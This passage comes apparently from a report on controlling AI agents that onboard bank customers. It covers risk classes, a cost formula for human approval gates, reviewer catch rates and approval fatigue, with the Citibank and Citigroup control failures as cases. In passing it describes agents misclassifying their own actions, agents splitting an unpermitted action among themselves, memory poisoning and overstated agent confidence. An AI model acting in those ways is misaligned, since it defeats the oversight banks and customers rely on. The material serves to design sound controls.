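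*Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (Kurz and Magg, 2025) proposes a "tiered" design for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but its tiers separate institutional from consumer services and are not levels of risk. The design sorts tasks by whether a legal rule forbids or requires something, and by whether the output leaves the firm. Work that leaves the firm involves a committee of specialised agents, not people. The design does require dual control for sensitive actions such as placing orders, but a bank could not use its labels to decide which onboarding actions need an officer. The distinction between internal and external output is still useful, especially the warning that an internal document needs a fresh check when someone reuses it outside the firm. For example, a frank internal note about an applicant's wealth could cause harm if an agent pasted it into a letter.

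| Scheme | What decides the class | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Impact and likelihood, with four kinds of checkpoint | Guidance, with firms' own accounts of their practice |
| Dayos | Severity, reversibility, feasibility of review | In use for IT requests; no error rates |
| Fatouros and colleagues | Type of action, severity, confidence, reversibility | Proposed; they have not carried out their evaluation plan |
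| Kurz and Magg | Forbidden or required; internal or external | Theoretical by design |
| Hsu and colleagues | Twelve classes graded by reversibility and consequence | Proposed, in a draft for comment |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Five levels of reversibility | Partly tested |

Waghmare and Sufi's tests are the most informative, partly because some results were unfavorable. They drew up a register of 536 tools that agents use and assigned each a level. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. His ratings matched the register for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. The disagreements were about questions such as whether an outsider might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A bank should expect similar disagreement, and could have two people classify its actions separately before it settles the list. Neither this work nor any of the other schemes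 has shown that sorting actions reduces harm in production.

### When closing the account comes too late

Opening a bank account is reversible only until money moves through it. The bank can close the account in minutes, but if a fraudster receives €20,000 and sends it abroad the same afternoon, closing the account the next day won't recover the money.

Undoing an action can do damage even when the undo is technically perfect. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the original version. In all four variants of the test, the restoration erased the second writer's work. A bank would cause the same kind of damage if it closed a wrongly opened account after the customer's salary had arrived and her rent payment was due.

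The risk class of an account opening therefore depends on what the customer can do next. If payments are blocked, a mistaken opening can still be corrected, so the opening can be classed as medium risk, and much of the risk moves to the action that sets the payment limit. A starting limit of €500 bounds the loss, so the bank can price it. In the EU this arrangement may still not satisfy the AML Regulation, but it makes sense where the rules leave the choice to the bank.

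### Searches that give something away

An agent can do harm just by reading data, though many access controls treat reading as safe and writing as dangerous. Hsu and colleagues mark reversibility as "not applicable" for agents that read or analyse data, and note that they left data leakage out of scope. That gap matters for onboarding. An agent that queries an outside fraud database with the reason "suspected money laundering" changes no record at the bank, but it tells another company about the suspicion. If the applicant later obtains her search history from that company, she learns of it too. Many countries make it an offence to tip off a customer about a report of suspicion.

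Waghmare and Sufi measured what a read/write rule misses by replaying 2,158 recorded runs by agents all built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval for writes would have paused 18 of those actions. A rule that also treated outgoing requests as possible disclosures, once the agent had read any data, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have increased the number of approval requests by nine, to 1,904. The whole gain came from treating web visits as possible data leaks, so the result supports that specific rule and is not a general success rate.

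According to IMDA, Tencent sets a similar boundary for its coding assistant, which may read files freely but needs approval for network requests. A bank can apply the same principle by classifying any search whose query leaves the bank as a message to an outsider.

### Ratings that settle the outcome

A risk rating is formally a preparatory step, since an officer or the policy engine decides afterwards whether to open the account. But suppose the invented bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whom the agent rates as high risk. A high-risk rating then determines the outcome in nearly every case, much as SCHUFA's credit score did in the case before the EU's Court of Justice. If the bank required an officer's approval for the refusal but not for the rating, the officer would have little left to decide.

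Fatouros and colleagues require at least an analyst's countersignature whenever an agent writes something that affects later reasoning, such as an entry in the system's long-term memory. They are concerned that an attacker might plant false information there. Honest mistakes spread the same way. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure leads other agents to reorder too much.

A preparatory action should have the same risk class as any decision it effectively determines. A bank can test whether a rating determines the outcome by changing the rating in old files and seeing how often the outcome changes. The same test applies to marking an identity as verified and to dismissing a sanctions match, because later steps rely on both without rechecking them.

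### Small actions that add up

An agent that may raise a payment limit by €500 without approval can do so ten times, adding €5,000 in total. In *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, a sequence of individually plausible actions caused harm in 21% of scored runs on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% depending on the model. Onboarding agents have a narrower set of tools than coding agents, so a bank's rate could be quite different.

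One remedy is to keep a running total of expected harm. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding how much checking each step needs, estimates the probability *p* that a step is wrong and the consequence *c* of the error on a scale from 0 to 1, so the step's expected harm is *p* × *c*. Expected values can be added even when the errors are linked, so a ledger can sum them over a whole task. For example, if the ceiling is 0.02 per application and each step has a 2% chance of error and a consequence of 0.3, each step adds 0.006. Three steps bring the total to 0.018. A fourth would take it to 0.024, which is over the ceiling, so the case goes to an officer.

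The ledger depends on accurate estimates, and it can understate the risk of steps that disable each other's safeguards. Verifying an identity, dismissing a sanctions match and assigning a low risk rating each look moderately risky because the bank expects the other two checks to catch a mistake. If the agent gets all three wrong, no check is left. The estimated consequence of each step therefore has to account for the steps already taken.

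Splitting the work among several agents makes the problem harder to see. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that builds a transaction and a third that submits it, so that together they do something none of them has permission to do alone. They recommend classifying the combined action as well as its parts. For the same reason, the running total should be kept for each application or customer rather than for each agent or session.

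### An agent that classifies its own actions

In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, the main agent decides which tier an action belongs to. In Kurz and Magg's design, an agent checks whether any legal rule applies to its task, and if it finds none, the task proceeds under ordinary IT controls. Both designs log the agent's reasoning, which helps an auditor later. But neither does much to catch a mistake when the decision is made, because the misunderstanding that leads an agent to a wrong action can also lead it to misclassify that action. For example, an agent that mistakes a sanctioned man for a harmless namesake will rate dismissing the match as routine.

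A fixed list outside the model is safer, provided the agent can ask for more scrutiny than the list requires but never less. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier applies written rules without a model and gives unrecognised actions the strictest class. IMDA likewise recommends refusing by default any new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Labels from a tool's supplier are not a substitute for the list. When Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own register, the two differed for 118 of 481 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the agent would need approval.

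A fixed list still depends on facts, which the agent may determine itself. If the rule is "open the account unless there is a sanctions match" and the agent has just dismissed the match, the agent has in effect classified its own action. The rule should instead use the result from the screening system. "Building automated approval that enforces limits" explains how software can enforce this.

### The ten actions, classified

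The table applies the steps to an individual who wants a current account without credit, in a country where the law lets the bank choose between human and automated approval. If the law requires a person to approve an action, that overrides the table. Refusals were the hardest actions to place. Most rest on judgement, and many refused applicants will go elsewhere without complaining, so errors stay hidden. Errors are easier to catch when a refusal rests on a plain fact, such as being under the minimum age, because the applicant can see the reason and correct a misread date.

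The list also misses the agent's failures to act, such as not referring or reporting a suspicious applicant. Only sampling the files that the agent passed as routine can reveal those omissions.

| Action | Class | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for a missing document | Low | Nobody can recall the message, but a standard request does little harm and the applicant will soon point out an error |
| 2. Send details to an outside database | Low for approved recipients and a fixed set of data; otherwise high | The bank cannot take back a disclosure, and extra data or a stated reason may reveal a suspicion |
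| 3. Mark the identity as verified | Medium | Later steps rely on it, and one misread document type could affect many files; a volume cap on new document types limits the damage |
| 4. Dismiss a possible sanctions match | High | An error can let in a sanctioned customer, harms outsiders, stays hidden and removes the warning from later checks |
| 5. Set the risk rating | Medium; high if it lowers an earlier rating or effectively decides the outcome | The bank can correct a rating, but too low a rating weakens monitoring without anyone noticing |
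| 6. Open the account | Medium with payments blocked; high otherwise | It creates a contract, and closing the account repairs an error only until money moves |
| 7. Set the payment limits | Medium up to a low starting limit, counting all increases together; high above it | The limit caps the possible loss, and money that has left may not return |
| 8. Refuse the application | High; medium for a plain factual ground that the applicant can correct | It harms the applicant, has legal significance and often goes unchallenged |
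| 9. Refer to a specialist | Low | An error costs some staff time and delay, and a person sees the case at once |
| 10. Report a suspicion | High | The bank cannot erase the report from the authorities' knowledge, and a false one can harm an applicant who may never learn of it |

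## Calculating when a human check is worth its cost

Where the law allows either human or automated approval, a bank can compare what an officer's approval saves with what it costs. For example, an officer who reviews routine account openings stops some that the bank should reject, but her time costs money, applicants have to wait, and she occasionally turns away a good customer. The bank can weigh these effects using six quantities, including the *catch rate*, which is the share of wrong proposed actions that a reviewer stops. All the values here are illustrative.

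| Symbol | Meaning | Routine account | Complex account |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the proposed action is wrong | 0.5% | 3% |
| d | Catch rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L | Loss if a wrong action takes effect | £2,000 | £40,000 |
| c | Cost of review and delay | £8 | £60 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer blocks a correct action | 1% | 1% |
| B | Loss from blocking a correct action | £150 | £150 |

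### Deriving the rule

Without a gate, the bank loses L whenever the agent is wrong, so the expected loss per case is p × L. For a routine account that is 0.5% of £2,000, or £10.

With a gate, the bank pays c on every case. It still suffers from the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. It also loses B when the reviewer blocks a correct action, which adds (1 − p) × f × B. The gate pays if these three amounts come to less than p × L. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves:

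p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check. For a routine account, the check saves 0.005 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £6.00 and costs £8 plus 0.995 × 0.01 × £150, or about £9.49. The bank would lose £3.49 on each check, or about £2,800 a day across 800 routine applications.

Solving for p gives the break-even error rate, (c + f × B) ÷ (d × L + f × B), which is about 0.79% here. At an error rate of 1%, the gate would be worth its cost. If the catch rate fell to 0.3, the break-even rate would rise to about 1.58%, so careless reviewing makes a gate both less safe and harder to justify. Better reviewing would not justify this gate either, since at p = 0.5% the officer would have to catch about 95% of the errors. "Making human approval a real check" reports the catch rates measured by researchers.

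For a complex account, the gate saves 0.03 × 0.6 × £40,000 = £720 and costs about £61. It breaks even at an error rate of about 0.26%. At the assumed 3% error rate, it would still save more than it costs if it caught only 6% of errors. The estimates therefore need not be precise for a complex account, but for a routine account, small changes in them can reverse whether the gate is worth its cost.

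An average error rate can also hide a group of cases worth checking. Suppose 700 of the 800 routine applications have an error rate of 0.2%, and the other 100, perhaps those with an unfamiliar type of payslip, have one of 2.6%. The average is still 0.5%, and a gate on all 800 still loses money. But a gate on the 100 would save £31.20 a case at a cost of about £9.46. The bank gains most from finding such groups, which requires a way to estimate p for different kinds of case.

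### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea of weighing the cost of an error against the cost of asking for help is older than AI agents. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple version in which, if a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. It should answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure, and a bank likewise only needs to know whether a case lies above or below its break-even rate.

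In the symbols used here, Chow's rule sends a case to a person when p is greater than c ÷ L. For a routine account that threshold is £8 ÷ £2,000, or 0.4%, so the rule would gate an action with an error rate of 0.5%. The formula above would not. The results differ because Chow's rule assumes the second decision-maker is perfect, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes. Setting d to 1 and f to 0 turns the formula above into Chow's rule. A bank that assumes its officers make no mistakes will therefore send them too many cases.

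Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for fallible reviewers and derives a rule close to the one here. Review pays if the chance that the machine is right is below 1 − r − c ÷ L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review. With the routine figures, r is 0.2% and c ÷ L is 0.4%, so review would pay only if the agent were right less than 99.4% of the time. It is right 99.5% of the time, so the gate again costs more than it saves. Lonkar derives the rule without data, but it supports the practical point that a single confidence threshold for every kind of decision will be wrong for most of them.

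A reviewer may also be good at some cases and poor at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, in which a model learns when to pass a case to a person by considering the person's likely errors as well as its own. The paper proved that the older reject option is a special case of this, where the person's expected loss is the same for every input. In its example, a skin cancer detection system that is unsure about an unusual type of melanoma should still make the decision if the doctor is even worse at recognising it. In onboarding, if neither the agent nor the officers can spot a well-forged payslip, sending payslips to the officers adds cost but little protection, and calling the employer would be more effective.

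Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested the idea on a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. The main cost setting treated a wrongful refusal as 0.057 times as costly as a missed fraud, not far from the invented bank's ratio of 0.075 (£150 to £2,000). The method estimated how likely each analyst was to be right about each case, then assigned the cases within workload limits. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average across the scenarios. But the nine analysts were simulated, and most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The result shows that the method works when human errors follow a learnable pattern. A bank would have to find out whether its own officers' errors do.

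### Why a model's confidence cannot simply stand in for p

Subtracting an agent's stated confidence in a proposal from 100% gives p only if that confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 99% of the files scored at 99% turn out to be right. Suppose the agent reports 99.7% confidence in a group of routine files. The implied error rate of 0.3% is below the break-even, so the bank lets the accounts open without review. If 2% of those files are in fact wrong, a gate would have saved an average of £24 a case at a cost of about £9.47.

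AI agents have overestimated their own success in recent tests. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models of the time 100 programming tasks and then had the same models judge whether the solutions were correct. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a success rate of 73%, but the actual rate was 35%. The figures were 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Blind Spots* (2026) found overconfidence of 13 to 41 percentage points in a newer set of models on command-line tasks. These tasks are much harder than reading a passport, so the gaps in onboarding may be smaller. But the routine break-even is at 99.2% confidence, where overestimating by one percentage point can change the decision.

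A bank can correct the scores using past outcomes. When Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard correction called Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's scores, the average gap between stated and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the correction does not improve how the scores rank solutions. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the models scored the correct one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A bank could use corrected scores of this quality to estimate its average error rate, but they would be almost no help in choosing which files to check. By contrast, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds agents' scores useful for ordering cases, though not as probabilities. A bank has to test on its own files whether the scores match actual success rates and whether they rank cases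 correctly.

It also has to test them at the level of the whole decision. If an agent reads ten fields with a 99.9% chance of getting each right, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 1%, which is above the routine break-even. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) points out that agents' errors compound over a series of steps and that outside tools add uncertainty. It estimates confidence from signals across the whole run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead trains the agent by rewarding stated confidence that matches the outcome. This helped small models predict earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail, and the positive results come from text-based test environments.

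Novel cases need separate treatment. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike the training data. A newly issued identity card is novel, and past outcomes cannot calibrate a score for a document that the bank has never processed. For familiar cases, the bank can ignore stated confidence and use the measured error rate in each group of similar files as p. "Moving an action from human approval to automated approval, and back" covers how many files this measurement requires.

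### When the reviewers run out of time

The formula treats each case separately, so it assumes an officer is always free. If a review takes 12 minutes and an officer has six productive hours a day, reviewing all 1,000 applications in a day takes 200 hours and requires 34 officers. Reviewing only the 200 that need closer scrutiny takes 40 hours and requires seven. Twelve minutes is probably too short for a complex file, and at 45 minutes each, those 200 files would require 25 officers.

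If the bank employed seven officers and still sent them all 1,000 files, each file would get about two and a half minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that, in general, the number of items multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the reviewers' available time. It cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. Overloaded reviewers tend to become more lenient, which lowers the catch rate in the formula.

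Delays build up before reviewers reach full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people reviewing AI output as a queue. The average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' time spent on the work. This factor is 1 when the reviewers are busy half the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The wait also grows when some files take much longer than others.

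Seven officers reviewing 200 twelve-minute files a day are busy about 95% of the time. If files arrive at random through the working day and review times vary widely, the model gives an average wait of about 34 minutes. An eighth officer would cut that to under eight minutes. With seven officers, a day of 220 applications leaves ten files unreviewed, and if every day is like that, the backlog grows by ten files a day.

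Errors that escape review lengthen the queue, because they often come back to the same team as complaints or investigations. In Bartolucci and Vivo's worked example, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of the drafts return for lengthy correction. If the manual team would have been busy less than about 76% of the time, the AI-assisted queue is slower despite the time saved. In the model, reviewers also check fewer drafts as the queue grows, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one simulation, a rise in the number of risky drafts raised the chance of error at which a check seemed worthwhile from 11% to 33%. This result comes from modelling rational reviewers, not observing real ones, but it agrees with the patent evidence.

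A bank should therefore value an officer's time by what she could otherwise have done with it. Spending twelve minutes on a routine file prevents £6 of expected loss. If the team has no spare time, those minutes are taken from reviews of complex files, each of which prevents £720. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. If the work exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, so that the excess causes delay rather than hasty approvals.

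Poor reviewing is a reason to review less under the cost formula, but it can force a bank with a fixed reliability target to review more. Software may then handle only the safest cases, because its results have to make up for the reviewers' mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many cases agents must send to people to meet such targets. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases under review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. In 311 of 496 configurations, every case went to a person.

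### The reported share of human oversight in running costs

Human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent doing a customer-service task in banking, according to the consultancy McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which cites prices from July 2026. Another 20% to 25% goes on tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. Oversight's share of total cost is lower, because fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent come on top. McKinsey attributes its cost figures to its own work and does not describe the banks or the calculation. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, repeats the oversight figure, credits McKinsey and correctly limits it to variable running costs.

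McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10% to 20% of agents' onboarding runs. The invented bank's 200 in 1,000 is at the upper end of that range. McKinsey also gives an illustrative projection, rather than a measured saving, in which the full cost of onboarding a customer falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30, based on what it calls standard benchmarks.

To decide whether to keep a human check, a bank has to compare the check's cost with the losses it prevents. McKinsey's percentages don't measure those losses, so a high share for oversight does not show that a bank is reviewing too much. The share also depends on the token price. If a run costs £1 in tokens and £3 in oversight, oversight makes up 75% of the total. If the token price halves, that share rises to 86%, although the officers do the same work.

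### When the same error repeats

Suppose a fault, such as misreading identity cards, affects 2% of the 800 routine cases each day, and staff find it after ten days. At 16 cases a day, it will have affected 160 cases. If each loses £2,000, the total loss is £320,000. An average error rate measured before the fault appeared would not predict this loss.

Gating all 800 cases to guard against such a fault loses about £2,800 a day in ordinary conditions. In under four months, those losses would exceed the £320,000 the gate was meant to protect. Sampling is much cheaper, at no more than £320 a day. If officers check 40 routine files a day after the accounts open and catch 60% of the errors in them, they will first find this fault in under three days on average. If they then look for more cases of it, the loss from the fault falls to around £84,000.

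*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which unreviewed errors feed into later unreviewed actions. If errors did not spread this way, the cheapest policy would be to review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. When errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. For an agent whose harm per action was about a third of the review cost, the model's optimal review rate was about a fifth of actions. A bank should not copy that fraction, because it depends on an assumed rate of spread, but the spread of errors is still a reason to review some actions that would not individually justify the cost.

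### What the formula cannot price

Legal duties override the formula, so from July 2027 an EU bank will probably need a person to approve each account opening, even if every routine check loses the bank £3.49. A bank should not enter the likely fine as L and compare it with the salaries it would save, because that treats breaking the law as an option it can pay for.

A similar problem arises with people's rights and with harm that falls outside the bank. For a refusal, L is the harm from turning away a good applicant. If the bank counts only its own £150 of lost business, then even at an error rate of 3% the check saves just £2.70, and the formula favours automating the refusal. That calculation omits the harm to the applicant, who may be unable to receive her wages. The bank should add an estimate of that harm to L, but a larger L does not replace her right to a review or an explanation.

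The bank may also lack reliable data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes this difficulty in fraud detection, where a purchase can prove fraudulent only if the company lets it through. Likewise, the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have been a good customer. It can therefore learn little about wrongful refusals from its records of past decisions. To measure them, it needs an independent second review of some refused files.

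For common losses, a bank can work out how large the loss must be for a check to cover its cost. The routine gate would break even if L were about £3,160 instead of £2,000, and a fraud team can probably judge whether its typical loss is above or below that. For rare harms, the range of plausible losses is too wide for this method. Suppose the agent wrongly dismisses a true sanctions match once in 10,000 cases. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.6 saves £6 a case if the resulting loss is £100,000, and £600 a case if it is £10 million. The cost of a review could easily lie between £6 and £600, and a bank that has never had such a case cannot tell which loss estimate is closer. It should gate the dismissal because of its risk class and use the formula only for actions whose losses it has seen.

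## Making human approval a real check

The cost formula assumed that an officer stops 60% of the agent's wrong proposals. A bank that has never tested its officers has no basis for that figure, and the most direct recent experiment found a much lower rate.

### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people read these requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused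 the command. Nothing dangerous ran when the others approved, because the vendor had changed only the displayed text.

Testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people gradually paying less attention to what they approve. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people at different points in their sessions, rather than the same person over time.

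When Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier (software that decides whether a command is safe enough to run), the classifier blocked 89% of them. The company published this result while making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the classifier doing well. It also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have stopped in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The human result is harder to dismiss because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers let more than six in seven through, although having no stake in the code may have made them careless.

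Anthropic says that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though some presumably just want something different, without having found an error. The difference suggests that people engage more with a readable proposal than with a stream of single commands. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

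A bank officer may be much better at catching errors than a programmer interrupted by a prompt, because she has training, answers for her decisions and reviews files as her main job. If she did no better, with a catch rate of 13.6%, the gate on routine accounts would break even only at an error rate of about 3.5%, seven times the assumed rate. The gate on complex accounts would still save £163 a case at a cost of about £61. At the 5% catch rate of the longest sessions, it would save £60 a case, slightly less than it costs.

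### Professionals who followed fair and biased advice alike

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject advice that would have helped them. In a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, found more algorithm aversion than automation bias.

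In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had members of the public do sums against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told these professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

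Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. But the advice did affect their choices. Participants without AI favoured women, while those who saw the generic model's grades discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2024), a unit of the JRC, omitted this effect when it reported that overseers largely ignored AI advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) later wrote that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it, which fits the data better.

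Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model. This may overstate how good the models were, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. The experiment also has no catch rate, because participants chose between two people rather than approving or stopping a proposed action. For a bank, the main lesson is that an officer may overturn a proposal because she prefers a different kind of applicant, not because the proposal was wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants overrode the models partly for that reason.

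The two experiments' findings are compatible because the experiments put people in different situations. The testers faced routine requests in the middle of other work, while the JRC's participants compared people they already had preferences about. An onboarding officer does both kinds of work. Confirming hundreds of similar account openings encourages her to approve them without much thought, and deciding whether to refuse someone leaves room for her prejudices.

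### Whether a weak check can do harm

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that a weak check does more damage than the errors it misses. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from research on human judgement that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable to use an algorithm that would otherwise be too unreliable or controversial, because a person appears to be in control. The agency and the software's supplier can then blame that person when something goes wrong (see "Deciding who answers for an action").

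Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have a say before the algorithm went into use. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly argues that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that doing so prevents harm in the case at hand. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was a proposal, called for mandatory tests of human oversight.

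Defenders of oversight can fairly object that Green's evidence comes from poorly designed checks. Reviewers who fail when they have little time and see only a score might do better with better evidence and fewer cases. But this is a reason to test the better design before relying on it, as Green asks.

The opinion article in The Business Times on measuring oversight says a human checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability, even when reviewers rarely intervene. This justifies the checkpoint only if the bank is open about its purpose. If an officer signs so that somebody is accountable, the bank should not also count that signature as the safeguard that makes a risky agent acceptable.

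Green wants the institution to reconsider the algorithm as well as the oversight. Removing only the reviewer would be open to the strong objection that it leaves the faulty system in place and lets through even the few errors she would have stopped. Where the law requires a human reviewer, a bank can apply Green's argument only by making the check work or by not using the agent.

At the illustrative 3% error rate, the agent makes six wrong proposals a day among the 200 complex files. An officer who catches 60% of them lets through between two and three, and one who catches 13.6% lets through about five. If the bank would not accept five wrong decisions a day, it should not use the agent on these files until it has measured its officers' catch rate.

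### Citibank and the Revlon loan

Adding approvers does not help if they all misunderstand the same screen. On 11 August 2020, Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. But it also sent them the whole outstanding principal from its own money, about $900 million in total.

Citibank's "six-eye" rule required one employee or contractor to enter such a payment, a second to check it and a third to give final approval. According to the trial court's findings, the loan software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and then directed the principal to an internal account. Directing the principal there required entries in three separate fields, but all three people believed one was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did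 not show how much. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning looked correct.

The approval step failed because it showed reviewers the settings but not their effect. A line reading "$900 million will leave the bank" would probably have stopped any of them. Having several reviewers added little protection because they all relied on the same mistaken belief about the software, and nobody checked the result another way.

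Citibank took more than two years to undo its mistaken wire transfers of August 2020. Some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but others refused and kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). A trial judge ruled in February 2021 that those lenders could keep the money. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022 in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), and Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

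### A trader and 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened next. The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

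The trader checked the size in a field that normally showed the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the system multiplied 58 million units by a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with 18 lines visible. Of these, 65 reported *hard blocks*, limits that the trader could not override. The rest were *soft blocks*, and the trader could dismiss them all with one click, without scrolling. One soft block covered the total value of the basket, but because of the missing price, its message said only that the system could not find the value. The trader dismissed the soft blocks. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, and the trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation screen that showed the remaining total of about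 $196 billion.

Controls later in the process suspended most of the orders, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total. The PRA considered the failings especially serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls.

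The warning window mixed orders that the system had already stopped with orders that needed a decision. It also buried the important message among hundreds of similar ones and let the trader dismiss them all without reading them. The missing value should have halted the order, because a control cannot check whether an amount is safe without calculating it.

The confirmation screen did show the correct amount, but it made no difference. By then the trader had checked the order against a false figure and dismissed hundreds of warnings. Clear display is therefore necessary but not enough. The FCA's main criticism was that London had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the firm's New York desk had had one since 2013. Such a block would have cancelled the entire order. Banks should not rely on a person to catch errors that a simple limit can stop every time.

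### What the officer should see

At the invented bank, the approval screen for opening an account might read: "Open a current account for Maria Keller, with outgoing payments limited to £500, starting today." The banking software should write this line from the request it will carry out. If the agent writes it, the officer is approving the agent's description, which may be wrong. For an action with several settings, the software should calculate the combined effect and put the amount, the recipient and anything irreversible at the top.

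The original evidence should appear beside the action. The officer cannot check a salary from an agent's summary that "the payslip confirms a salary of £2,900". She needs the payslip itself, with the salary marked, and the date and result of the sanctions search. The agent's summary can help her navigate a long file, provided each statement links to its source document.

The officer also needs to see the evidence against the proposal. An agent that recommends opening an account will tend to present a coherent case for it, so the bank should have separate software collect the contrary facts: sanctions matches the agent dismissed, documents that disagree, missing information, and anything unusual compared with similar applicants. If the agent dismissed a match because the birth dates differ, the officer should see both dates and their sources. A second model could look for further reasons to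 refuse, but it may miss the same facts if it shares the agent's weaknesses.

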